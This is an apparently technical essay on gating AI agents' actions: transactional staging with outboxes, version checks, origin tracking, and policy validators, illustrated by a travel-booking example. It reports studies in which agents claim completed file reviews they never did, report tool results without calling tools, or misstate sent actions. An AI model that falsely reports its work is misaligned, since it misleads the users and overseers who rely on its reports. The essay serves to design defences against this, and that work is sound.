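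Messages and other external actions go into an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the permission that authorizes it, whether the system has released it, and a key that prevents the system from sending it again after a crash.

Cordon also labels every tool result and records which later results, changes and messages draw on it. In the outage example, this record links the log to the summary and the summary to the message, even if the summary no longer contains the exact text of the key.

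At the end, the validator examines the origins, the permissions, the changed files and the waiting messages together. The condition for committing a transaction T is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D), where Cₜ = (Iₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

A task may commit only if it meets three conditions. It must be valid under the constraints Cₜ, which combine the user's current intention Iₜ, the agent's authority Aₜ and the system's policy Pₜ. All its outside effects E must still be in the outbox. The system must also still be able to restore everything the task wrote (W) or deleted (D). The subscript t stands for time, because a user may change their mind or withdraw a permission while the agent is working. The arrow runs only one way, so a task that meets all three conditions doesn't have to commit, and a person can still refuse it.

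If the validator rejects the outage task, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the chat message. If the validator approves the task, Cordon moves the files into the real workspace and releases the message.

For booking 17, W would contain the new hotel and version number, D would be empty, and E would contain the reservation and the email. Mohammadi and colleagues' system would make the reservation immediately, because the office can cancel it. Cordon's rule keeps the reservation in the outbox, which avoids a cancellation fee, but the agent can't put a confirmation number in the email because the hotel hasn't issued one yet.

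Tracking origins is difficult because anything in a language model's context can influence what it writes. A cautious tracker would treat every message written after the model read the logs as derived from them, and would delay harmless messages. A more lenient tracker would have to identify which earlier results influenced the message, and could get that wrong.

Cordon also depends on accurate definitions of what each tool reads, writes and affects, and Chen and colleagues limit their guarantees to operations that the system can observe. Existing tool descriptions provide little of this information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight problems with outside effects and the tool capability that would prevent each. The Model Context Protocol's standard annotations, short labels describing a tool's behaviour, don't fully express any of these capabilities.

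### What the tests of Cordon found

Chen and colleagues ran Cordon inside a commercial agent, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first test had 45 workflows across six kinds of work, including coding, customer support and office tasks. Each workflow had a risky effect, such as leaking a secret, changing sensitive settings or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent committed the risky effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 only after the damage and missed 26.

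Chen and colleagues built the suite around the kinds of failure that Cordon targets. They paired nine types of existing defence with five types of risk that emerge over several steps. Each defence faced only five cases, and the 14 successes are the total for nine defences tested separately. An office that ran several together might do better. The perfect score is good evidence that Cordon's mechanism does what its designers intended, but weak evidence about how it handles risks they didn't have in mind.

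A gate that blocked everything would also have stopped all 45, so Cordon's effect on ordinary tasks matters just as much as what it stops. On a subset of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the success rate was 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, it was 100% in both cases. Chen and colleagues regard the τ-bench difference as normal variation. Frequent false alarms would have lowered these scores, so Cordon seems not to interfere with routine work, at least on tasks the agent already handled well.

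The researchers also timed the 45 risky workflows under three approval policies: approving the risky step, rejecting it, and mixing the two. The times in this table include the wait for approval.

| Policy | Mean time per task | Median time per task | Model calls | Tokens | Approval events |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | 25.16 s | 162 | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Approve | 31.35 s | 30.74 s | 119 | 1.36 million | 45 |
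| Reject | 23.64 s | 21.88 s | 125 | 1.42 million | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | 28.74 s | 127 | 1.45 million | 40 |

Approving every step made tasks 22.7% slower on average, while rejecting made them 7.5% faster. Without the approval waits, tasks under Cordon took 24.6–27.9% less time than tasks without it. Chen and colleagues attribute the saving to stopping unsafe work before the agent makes more model calls on it. This explanation fits the rejected runs better than the approved ones, which used the fewest model calls.

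An office shouldn't expect the same saving on ordinary tasks, which have no risky step and so nothing to cut short. Cordon's own processing took 22.2–23.4% of the running time in these tests, again excluding approval waits. That share is probably a better guide to how much time Cordon adds to ordinary tasks.

In a separate trial, the researchers measured how well Cordon discards failed work. They scripted five failures, with no model involved, and compared Cordon with three ways of undoing changes in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. They then tested whether the work could resume.

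| Method | Median time to undo | Median time for the whole trial | Median differences left | Successful resumptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore and Git reset left a median of 73 differences because they don't remove files that Git isn't tracking. Adding the clean command removes those files and makes the comparison fairer. With that command, Git failed only in the scenario where the agent had changed file permissions, which Git doesn't fully record. Cordon's undo step is fast because Cordon prepares for failure beforehand. That preparation makes the whole trial 70 to 80 milliseconds longer, which hardly matters when model calls take seconds.

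### Simpler ways to stage work

Staging means holding a change in a copy or a queue until a person or program has checked it. Many tasks can do this with a simpler system than Cordon.

The simplest method is a dry run, in which the agent does its work but the host only reports what the agent would have changed. GitHub's *Staged Mode* runs an automated workflow in full but replaces every write with a preview, such as the title and text of a new issue. Developers can also preview only one type of output and let the others take effect. GitHub recommends trying a new workflow on a real event, adjusting the instructions until the preview looks right, and then turning the mode off. The next run starts afresh and may produce something different, so a dry run tests the agent's general behaviour but can't serve as approval of a particular change.

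*Gecko* (2026) goes further and simulates the tools. A second language model writes the tools' responses, and the agent uses them to test and revise its plan before using the real tools. This can expose an inconsistent plan, but it can't confirm a hotel's price, for example, because the second model made up the price in the simulation.

For files, an agent can work on a separate branch, as with a pull request, or in a separate working copy. Git's worktree feature gives each agent its own folder. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that this duplicates every file, even those the agent won't touch, and suits text better than large binary files. Snapshots of individual files take less space but miss some changes. For example, the coding agent Claude Code's snapshots don't capture the effects of shell commands, such as installing a package (Wang and Zheng, *Fork, Explore, Commit*, 2026).

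Wang and Zheng's own system, BranchFS, uses copy-on-write. A new branch shares all its files with the original, and the system copies a file only when the agent first changes it. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte. Several branches can run at once, and the first to commit invalidates the rest. To avoid conflicts, the original becomes read-only while any branch exists. This works for a folder that only one agent uses, but in the travel office, staff would be unable to change bookings until the agent had finished.

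Database transactions can also hide a set of changes until commit, but *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains why they suit agents poorly. Transactions are meant for short pieces of work. A long one forces the database to keep old versions of its records, and it doesn't survive as a named draft that someone could come back to. If an agent's proposal had to wait overnight for a manager, the transaction would have to stay open until morning.

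Some newer databases offer branches that work much like Git's. Ang, Durand and colleagues tested four of them, plus two methods in the standard database PostgreSQL, on five patterns of agent work. No system completed all five within the two-hour limit. The two strongest, Neon and Dolt, had opposite weaknesses. Neon read data at nearly full speed but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt did both almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes built up. Only Dolt fully supported both comparing and merging branches.

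The tests used as many as 1,000 branches, because some agents explore many alternatives before choosing one. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents using Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. An office that needs one branch per task is well below that load.

A task that uses both files and a database needs matching copies of each. In an example from Ang, Huang and colleagues, an agent examines a database from a running Python program. If the system branches only the database, the program's memory keeps outdated information about the tables. If the system branches only the program, the agent's experimental changes leak into the shared database.

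None of these copies can hold back an email. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that discarding a branch doesn't undo network traffic, and that a complete system would have to buffer outside actions until commit. The travel office could do this with a transactional outbox, an older pattern that *Stop Means Stop* describes. The software saves an instruction to send the email in the same database transaction as the hotel change, and a separate process sends the email later. If the transaction fails, neither the hotel change nor the instruction is saved.

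### Staging in an application that many people share

GitLab has considered applying the same idea to everything on its platform. In its *UX Proposal*, an agent would read live data, but its writes would be buffered. The user would then see a single list of changes to code, comments and other records, and could approve all, some or none of them. Notifications would go out only at commit. The argument for this is that users who are prompted before each action have to consent before they know what the agent will produce.

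The document describes this as a long-term concept and explicitly not a near-term plan. It lists what GitLab would have to build, and credits part of that thinking to an AI. The platform would need to intercept every write, delay notifications, display changes to many kinds of record, and detect edits that other people made in the meantime. Partial approval is hard because changes can depend on each other. If the user rejects a new issue, a comment the agent wrote for it can't be posted. If the agent read only live data, it also wouldn't find an issue it had just staged. Cordon avoids this by having the agent read from the shadow copy.

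GitHub has released a more limited version. Since July, according to GitHub (2026), agents that label, assign or close issues can submit these changes as suggestions. The agent rates its confidence in each change. High-confidence changes apply automatically, and the rest wait for review, where people can accept them one at a time or all together. GitHub describes this as a convenience and warns that it isn't a security control, because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the suggestion and make the change directly.

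GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a stronger arrangement, in which the agent has no write permission. The agent records its requests in a structured form, and a separate job with its own permissions carries out the ones that the configuration allows. This is an outbox, and it also deals with the missing confirmation number. When the agent requests a new issue, it gets a temporary identifier to use in later requests, and the system replaces that identifier once the real issue exists. The agent can also make one request depend on another, so that if the first fails, the system never attempts the second.

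The travel office could use both features. The email would contain a placeholder for the confirmation number and depend on the reservation, so it wouldn't be sent if the reservation failed. But a failed email wouldn't cancel the reservation, because GitHub's dependencies don't reverse operations that have already succeeded.

### What to tell the agent while its email is queued

Once the email is in the outbox, the host has to return some result to the agent. If it returns "success", the agent will probably tell the staff member that the traveller has been informed. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses "false return" for a call that reports success without doing what the agent asked, and "false success" for a claim of completion that fails verification. An outbox that returned "success" whenever it accepted a message would produce a false return each time.

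Agents sometimes misstate what they have done even when the tool's answer is accurate. *HINTBench* (2026) includes a category for these mistakes, such as telling the user that an order has been submitted when it is still a draft. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misstating what it had done. Because the figure covers only reported failures, it doesn't show how often agents do this overall.

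The host's reply should therefore make clear that the email hasn't gone out. GitHub gives the agent an identifier for each queued request, which, according to its documentation, "acknowledges recording, not execution success". *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) adds an estimated waiting time when an action needs approval. The agent can continue other work or tell the user that the action is pending, and the system notifies it of the decision later. For booking 17, the reply could read, "Queued, not sent. Waiting for the hotel change to commit."

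The host also needs separate status labels for the later stages. With only "pending" and "done", an agent couldn't tell a sent email from one that the office had cancelled. *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a voice assistant that hands longer jobs to a second agent. Its task records distinguish jobs that are queued or running from those that are completed, failed or cancelled.

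An agent may lose track of even a clear status message. In one run from *Async-RBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle late results, an agent put off dealing with a result and then tried to import the file that came with it, but the tool rejected the attempt. A travel-office agent could similarly queue the email and later try to record the traveller's reply to it. The host should refuse any action that depends on an unsent message and repeat the message's status in the refusal.

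While planning, the agent should see its staged changes as if they were real. When it looks up booking 17 to work out the remaining budget, it needs the new hotel's price. The host can return that price with a label such as "proposed", so that the agent can use it in calculations without telling anyone it is settled.

The agent's last message also needs to be validated before the staff member sees it. Chen and colleagues, like Kung and Robinson, require this for a final answer. If the staff member needs an answer before the commit, the host can add a status line taken directly from the outbox, such as "Email to traveller: not yet sent", which will be correct even if the agent's own summary is wrong.

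## Checking that a proposal refers to real and current records

The agent's request to move booking 17 to hotel H208 names a booking, a version of that booking and a hotel. Before the host applies the budget or any other rule, it has to confirm that these records exist and still contain what the agent read. This reference check has five parts, and each depends on the earlier ones passing. For example, the host can check whether H208 is a hotel only after confirming that H208 exists.

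| Check | Question about the request |
|---|---|
| Existence | Are there records for booking 17 and H208? |
| Type | Is H208 a hotel, as opposed to a flight or a supplier? |
| Ownership | Does booking 17 belong to the traveller in this task? |
| Source | Did H208 come from the office's hotel search? |
| Freshness | Is booking 17 still at version 5? |

### Existence and type

Models invent references often enough to make the existence check worthwhile. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and looked up the software packages in their answers. The share of package mentions that referred to packages that did not exist at the time ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. The same 104 invented names appeared in the answers of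 all five models. The test didn't cover agents that can look packages up, which may do better.

Searching the web doesn't remove the problem, though. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. The share that didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, ranged from 3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 13% (Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research mode). These addresses had probably never existed.

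The researchers then gave three models a tool for checking links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, also called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. This is a good reason to put the check in the host, which can refuse a dead link however often the model repeats it.

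The tool could not classify 10–20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visitors. In a sample of these, 89% were live or merely blocked. An existence check therefore needs "unknown" as a third result. A host that treated "unknown" as "doesn't exist" would mostly be rejecting good references.

In tool calls, models are more likely to invent a value than a tool. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that fit on one graphics card, including Qwen3.5-27B, on requests to 157 medical-imaging and biomedical tools. None called a nonexistent tool, but 5.5–19.7% of their calls, depending on the model and its settings, contained a value with no basis in the request or the tool's schema. When a request left out a required value, models made one up in up to 62.1% of cases. The study did not include the leading hosted models, whose rates may be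 lower.

Tzanis and Klontzas also built agents that can't invent values. A program lists the candidate values it finds in the request and the schema, and a model only picks from the list. If a required value is missing, the program asks the user for it. None of the 33,945 argument values was invented. The agents still made wrong choices. When a required value was missing, they filled the gap with another value from the request in 2 to 6 of 174 cases. The travel office could do something similar by having the agent pick a hotel from search results that the host has stored.

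A proposal can refer to a record that exists but is the wrong one. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 package names that Churilov's models invented, and at least one of those packages carried malware. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models run locally, counted 179 warnings about suspicious package names, half of them for packages that did exist. One was `pil`, but the image library that programmers usually want is called Pillow.

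Checking a record's type is easy to forget. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a memory system for coding agents in which a new decision can replace an earlier log entry by including that entry's identifier. The software rejects an identifier that matches no entry or more than one. It doesn't check the entry's type, so a decision could replace a bug report by mistake and remove it from the summary that agents read. In the travel office, the handler can avoid this by looking for H208 only in the hotel list, which checks existence and type together.

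### Ownership and source

If the agent writes booking 71 instead of 17, the request may still refer to a real booking. To catch the error, the host has to compare the booking's traveller with the task's traveller, taking both from its own records. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), on agents that leak private information through tool calls, proposes a monitor built this way. The monitor takes the customer account and permitted destination from the tool's registration and the purpose from the active task, and it ignores any claim of authority in the arguments. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies the same principle to facts about a customer. The host derives the facts it needs from the real records, so a note saying that the customer has approved something doesn't count as approval.

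The host should not guess which project a request belongs to. Malo and Qiu's server handles several projects at once, and it refuses a request that could belong to more than one of them if nothing else identifies the right one. If the server was started for one project and the agent names another, the server returns an error, because if it silently redirected the change, the agent would continue as if the change had been made in the project it named.

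The source check asks where each value came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents a system, PACT, that attaches a tag to every value *v*:

π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩

Here O is the set of sources that contributed to the value, τ is its trust level and B is the set of conditions it has yet to meet. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the sources and unmet conditions of both, and the lower of the two trust levels:

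merge = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

If the agent writes a message using a price from the office's database and a sentence from an unknown sender's email, the message gets the email's trust level. PACT then checks each argument against the rules for its role. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) explains that a web page may supply the body of an email but never its recipient.

Simpler code may be enough for routine forms. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an invoice-processing system that checks whether the agent took each field from the correct source, without calling a model. Asking a second model to judge the values is less dependable. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), four model judges scored tool arguments with and without seeing where the values came from. Seeing the source mostly made the judges readier to accept correct values, raising the average score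 of those values by 6 to 14 points but changing the scores of wrong values by less than 4.

### Tool results as claims with a source and a time

A result from an external tool records what a source reported at a particular moment. The host should store it with its source, time and confirmation status, for example "H208, price 650, from the hotel supplier at 10:02, not yet confirmed".

The text that reaches the model often leaves such details out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. This text may not mention that the tool cut off a list, searched only some of the records or estimated a value. An agent that sees twenty hotels, all above 600, might tell the traveller that nothing cheaper exists, even though the tool stopped after twenty. The host can prevent this by recording, with the results, how much the tool searched.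 The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording which later steps used each result, as Cordon does, so that a correction to a result can reach every step that depended on it.

These records also let the host check what an agent says it has read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted within their context windows. The models included Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok-4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 52.8% of those runs it still claimed that its review was complete. Claude Fable 5 opened every file most often, in 47 of 100 runs, but it claimed to have done so in 39 of the other 53.

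The test was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. If a proposal depends on the claim "I read all the hotel's conditions", the host can check its log to see whether a tool ever returned them.

Sometimes an agent reports a result without running any tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that this happened in 0% of runs with GPT-4o and 42.5% with Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest rate. These are older models, and much of the problem came from the test program, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then ended the run without making the call. A source check would catch such an answer, because the log would contain nothing to support it.

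### The version check

The version check is a form of Kung and Robinson's method, applied to individual records. It has three steps:

1. Whenever the host gives the agent a record, it notes the record's version.
2. When the agent makes a proposal, the host attaches the list of versions that the proposal depends on, called its read set.
3. At commit, the host compares every version in the list with the current one. If they all match, it makes the change and raises the version of each record it writes. If any differ, it changes nothing and sends the agent the current records. The comparison and the change form one atomic step, meaning that no other change can take place partway through.

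Suppose booking 17 has a budget of 1,200. The agent reads it at version 5, with a flight at 500 and a hotel at 600, and proposes switching to hotel H315 at 660, for a total of 1,160. Meanwhile, a staff member adds a rail ticket for 60. With the old hotel, the total is also 1,160, so the ticket commits and the booking moves to version 6. Each change fits the budget on its own, but together they would cost 500 + 660 + 60 = 1,220. The version check catches the conflict because the agent's proposal is based on version 5 and the booking is now at version 6. After rereading the booking, the agent can propose a hotel for at most 640.

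For a single record, a database can do the comparison and the change in one command:

`UPDATE bookings SET hotel = 'H315', version = 6 WHERE id = 17 AND version = 5`

If the booking is no longer at version 5, the command matches no record and changes nothing. Some web services let a program do the same by attaching an If-Match condition to a request, which the service then applies only to the expected version.

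The check and the write need to happen in a single step. Zheng and colleagues also tried a program that read the record, checked it and then wrote to it in a separate command. When they forced a competing change between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. No writes were unsafe when the write command itself included a version check.

The host has to enforce a shared limit, because agents can exceed it even when they see the latest total. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of agents running the model gpt-6-sol a shared limit of 20 commands. All five ordinary teams exceeded it, as did four of the five that could see a live count. No team went over when the host refused the twenty-first command. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the result fits the logic of the rail-ticket example.

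### Why the check is equivalent to taking turns

Heng states what the version check guarantees. The committed changes have the same effect as if the agents had taken turns, in the order of their commits, on three conditions:

- Every proposal lists everything it depended on.
- Every write raises the version of the record it changes.
- The comparison and the writes happen in one atomic step.

When a proposal commits, everything in its read set is unchanged since the agent read it, so the agent would have seen the same records if it had done all its work at that moment. This holds for every commit, so the agents could have reached the same final state by working one at a time, in commit order. The comparison assumes that the language model gives the same answers in both cases, although it may answer differently on a second attempt.

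The guarantee doesn't make a change correct, since even an agent working alone can choose a bad hotel. It also covers only records within the atomic step. The hotel keeps its room inventory on its own computers, so the office can't compare and change it in the same step as booking 17. The office can ask the hotel to hold the room and price, or it can check the price again just before booking and accept the short gap between the check and the booking.

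The first condition is the hardest for a language model to meet, because the read set has to include everything in the model's context that influenced the proposal, even if the final tool call doesn't mention it. In a simulation of a phone company's customer service, Heng changed a fact in the company's records after the agent had read it. Checks on the current state let the agent act on the old fact in all 10 runs, because each change was allowed at the time. A check on the full read set stopped all 10. The agent, again gpt-6-sol, never reread the fact on its own. Heng changed the records deliberately, so the test doesn't measure how often such changes happen in practice.

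The host can't see which parts of the context the model used, a difficulty that Cordon's tracking of origins shares. A change to a dismissed hotel can block the proposal if the read set is too wide, while a read set that is too narrow may leave out the price list that settled the choice. Some information never passes through the host, such as a timetable the traveller pasted into a message or something the model learned in training.

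A read can also influence a decision without leading directly to a write. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes one agent that reads a support ticket and passes its assessment to another. If a third agent rewrites the ticket in the meantime, the first agent's read is out of date, but the system never checks it because the first agent writes nothing. This happened in 3% of the sessions in that pilot. The host could detect the outdated read by attaching the ticket's version to the assessment and adding that version to the second agent's read set.

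The host should also supply the version numbers itself. In the definition of "change hotel", the model fills in `expected_version` and may get it wrong. Zheng and colleagues replayed proposals from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. When the host used the model's version number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the version it had recorded. Phi-4-mini caused most of the unsafe writes, and the version it wrote differed from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If it read version 5 but wrote 6, the rail ticket would bring the current version to 6, so the numbers would match and the over-budget hotel would go through. The office should therefore ignore the model's number or remove that argument from the action.

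Version checks also stop many harmless changes. If a colleague adds a dietary note to booking 17, the version rises and the host rejects the hotel change, although the note doesn't affect it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the version check blocked 80% of proposals when the competing change was harmless. A check that tested the relevant conditions at the moment of the write blocked none of them, but it missed all five hazards that its conditions didn't cover. After a needless block, an agent usually has to read the booking again and repeat the request, which is a much smaller problem than an over-budget booking.

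### When a real and current record is the wrong one

H208 may exist, come from the office's own hotel search and have an up-to-date price, yet be in the wrong town. Gurram measured how much damage such an error can do. After an agent wrote its first tool call, the test program replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as another city, another patient or a date 180 days away. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven older models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where every call, including the altered one, ran without an error, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the strange result and repeat the call with the right value. Because the test program inserted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often models make them.

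A source check can approve the same kind of mistake. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent finds the legal team's address in the company directory and uses that instead. The address is real and comes from a trusted source, but the user never asked for it. A check on sources alone approved all 50 test cases of this type.

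Their system also compares each sensitive argument with a structured record of what the user authorised. A directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into the right address. The system blocked all 50 wrong values and allowed all 50 legitimate requests in the same set. A stricter method that required every value to appear word for word in the request also blocked all the wrong values, but it rejected 16 of the legitimate requests.

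These tests supplied a correct record of what the user intended, which a live system would have to extract from the request. The comparison also depends on a complete directory. In a separate test with the addresses of online services, the system allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. When it sent the unresolved cases to a user who always answered correctly, it allowed 28.

Comparing a proposal with the user's request is less useful when the user has left the choice to the agent. *Standing, Not Truth* gives the example of "add one dependency", where the software package's name can only come from a catalogue. The staff member's request to change the hotel is similar because it never mentions H208. If the host accepted only hotels that the user had named, it would refuse the task. It can instead check H208 against facts already in the booking, such as the town and dates.

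Even then, the hotel list may be wrong. If the supplier has entered the wrong town for H208, the source check still passes because the value comes from the trusted source. The office would need a second source, such as the hotel's website or a map, to discover the error.

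## Checking a proposal against rules and invariants

The host has now confirmed that H208 is a hotel from the office's own search and that booking 17 is still at version 5, but the change may still break one of the office's rules. A list of permitted tools can't detect this, because the agent is allowed to use "change hotel" and the problem would be the hotel it picked. For the same reason, *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which generates tests for validation gates, uses a permitted tool in every violating test case, such as a money transfer above the policy's limit.

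### Preconditions, invariants and policy rules

An invariant applies to committed state after every action. For booking 17, the invariant is that the costs stay within the budget:

f + h ≤ B

Here f is the price of the flight, h is the price of the hotel and B is the budget.

A precondition must hold before a particular action runs. Developers can work out some preconditions by substituting the action's result into the invariant. "Change hotel" replaces h with a new price h′, so the booking stays within budget only if f + h′ ≤ B, which means h′ ≤ 1,200 − 500 = 700. The same invariant limits a new flight price to 600 and stops anyone from cutting the budget below 1,100.

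A developer can easily miss one of these. Without the check on "change budget", for example, a manager can lower the budget to 1,000 and leave the booking over its limit. A safer method is for the host to work out the booking that any proposed change would produce and test the invariant on the result. If a booking starts within its budget and the host refuses every change that would take it over, it will always stay within budget. Other preconditions are unrelated to the invariant, such as the requirement that the new hotel have a free room on the right dates.

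A policy rule is an instruction to staff and agents, usually in ordinary language. The travel office might require a manager's approval for changes within two days of travel, or require the agent to get a clear yes from the traveller before changing the hotel. Rules like these often concern how a change came about. A booking looks the same in the database whether or not the traveller agreed to the hotel. To enforce the rule, the office has to turn it into a precondition, such as "the traveller has agreed to this hotel at this price".

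*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how programs use language models, ranks constraints by how strongly the program enforces them. A constraint that appears only in the prompt is the weakest, one that code checks is stronger, and one built into what the model is able to do is stronger still. Mentioning the budget in the agent's instructions would be the weakest option, and comparing the total with the budget in the handler would be stronger. A payment card with a limit of 1,200 would be the strongest of the three, because the limit would hold even if the handler had a bug.

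When a fact is missing, the wording of a rule can determine whether a call goes through. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into code gates with two forms of rule: "forbidden" rules, which block a call while a condition holds, and "precondition" rules, which block a call until a condition holds. Suppose the hotel list has no price for H208. The forbidden rule "block if the total is over 1,200" lets the change through, because nothing shows that the total is over the limit. The precondition rule "allow only if the total is at most 1,200" blocks it. NOMOS therefore favours the precondition form for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

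### What code can compute and what needs the conversation

Code can test a condition if the records contain the answer. Some of the office's conditions depend on what people have said.

| Condition for changing the hotel | Kind | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The total stays within 1,200 | Invariant | The office's records |
| The hotel has a free room | Precondition | The hotel's reply to a query |
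| A manager has approved a late change | Policy rule | The office's records, if managers log approvals there |
| The traveller has agreed to the new hotel | Policy rule | The conversation |

τ²-bench is a set of simulated customer-service jobs. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) estimate in *PolicyGuard* that about two-thirds of the requirements in its airline tasks concern procedure, such as offering insurance and getting the customer's explicit consent. Their checker is a language model that reads the whole conversation before each change. When they tested a version that could not see the conversation, no change got through in any of the 104 runs where a change was the right outcome. Chen and colleagues' argument for Cordon applies here too, because that version could not see what made a change right or wrong.

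Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system whose Python checks use only the call's arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 72% of the tasks in all four attempts with no checker, 58% with ToolGuard and 78% with the checker that reads the conversation. ToolGuard lowered Sonnet's score because it blocked legitimate changes. With GPT-5.4, ToolGuard raised the score from 46% to 52%, and the checker that reads the conversation raised it to 58%.

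Model judges have the opposite weakness: they get plain facts wrong. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 recheck about 160 tool calls that a code checker had already classified, and the two disagreed on 77. In 30 of those, the model was wrong about a fact that could be settled from the transcript. Four times, it classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. The code was wrong in three cases, and one remained unresolved.

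The other 43 disagreements were about what the policy means. In 24 of them, the question was whether a customer's single "yes" covers several announced changes or only the next one. An unprotected agent broke the airline's policy in 66.3% of its changes under the strict reading and 36.8% under the lenient one. An office has to settle such questions before anyone can write the rule, whether code or a model will apply it.

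Using code where it can do the job also has practical advantages. *SOCpilot* (2026), a system that checks a model's proposed responses to security incidents, uses a rule engine because it gives the same proposal the same verdict every time, leaves a record that an auditor can follow, and doesn't change when a provider updates its model.

A few short checks can substantially raise an agent's success rate. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four for the τ²-bench airline tasks, including one on whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, and 78% of the observed failures left the database in the wrong state without producing an error. The checks raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they ran that experiment only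 once. The checks added little on retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own conditions.

Some rules are unsuited to runtime checks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites a rubric that reserves these checks for conditions that are observable, determinate and time-sensitive. "Choose a hotel the traveller will like" isn't determinate, so it belongs in the agent's instructions or with a human reviewer.

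### How JevAct checks a proposal

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate that uses code for facts in the records and a model for facts in the conversation. The model, Kev-27B, takes a text and some questions with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Each step of the agent's work goes through four stages:

1. **Propose.** The agent's model writes a message, which may contain tool calls.
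2. **Trigger.** The host looks for a call that changes records, or for a hand-off, in which the agent gives up or transfers the customer to a person. Any other message goes ahead unchecked.
3. **Check.** The gate passes the proposal or flags it with a note about the problem.
4. **Commit or revise.** The host carries out a proposal that passes. It discards a flagged one and asks the agent for another, showing it the note for that one reply only.

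Kev only answers questions and never picks an action, unlike reviewers that replace a proposal with their own.

Before any of this can run, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, has to turn the written policy into checks. For each tool that changes records, it writes 12 or more yes/no questions. Each tests a single fact that Kev can find in the conversation, such as whether the user asked to cancel or only enquired. It then writes a Boolean rule to combine the answers, because policies contain alternatives. For example, the airline allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds, but a plain checklist would require all four.

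Next, the compiler writes a Python function for the sums and date comparisons, which Kev does badly. The function reports a violation only when the records prove it. The compiler then sees up to 16 logged calls that the code flagged and can repair the code once. On airline tasks reserved for testing, this repair cut false alarms from 11.3% of correct calls to 1.4%. In one bug, the code read the error message "User not found" as a customer's record.

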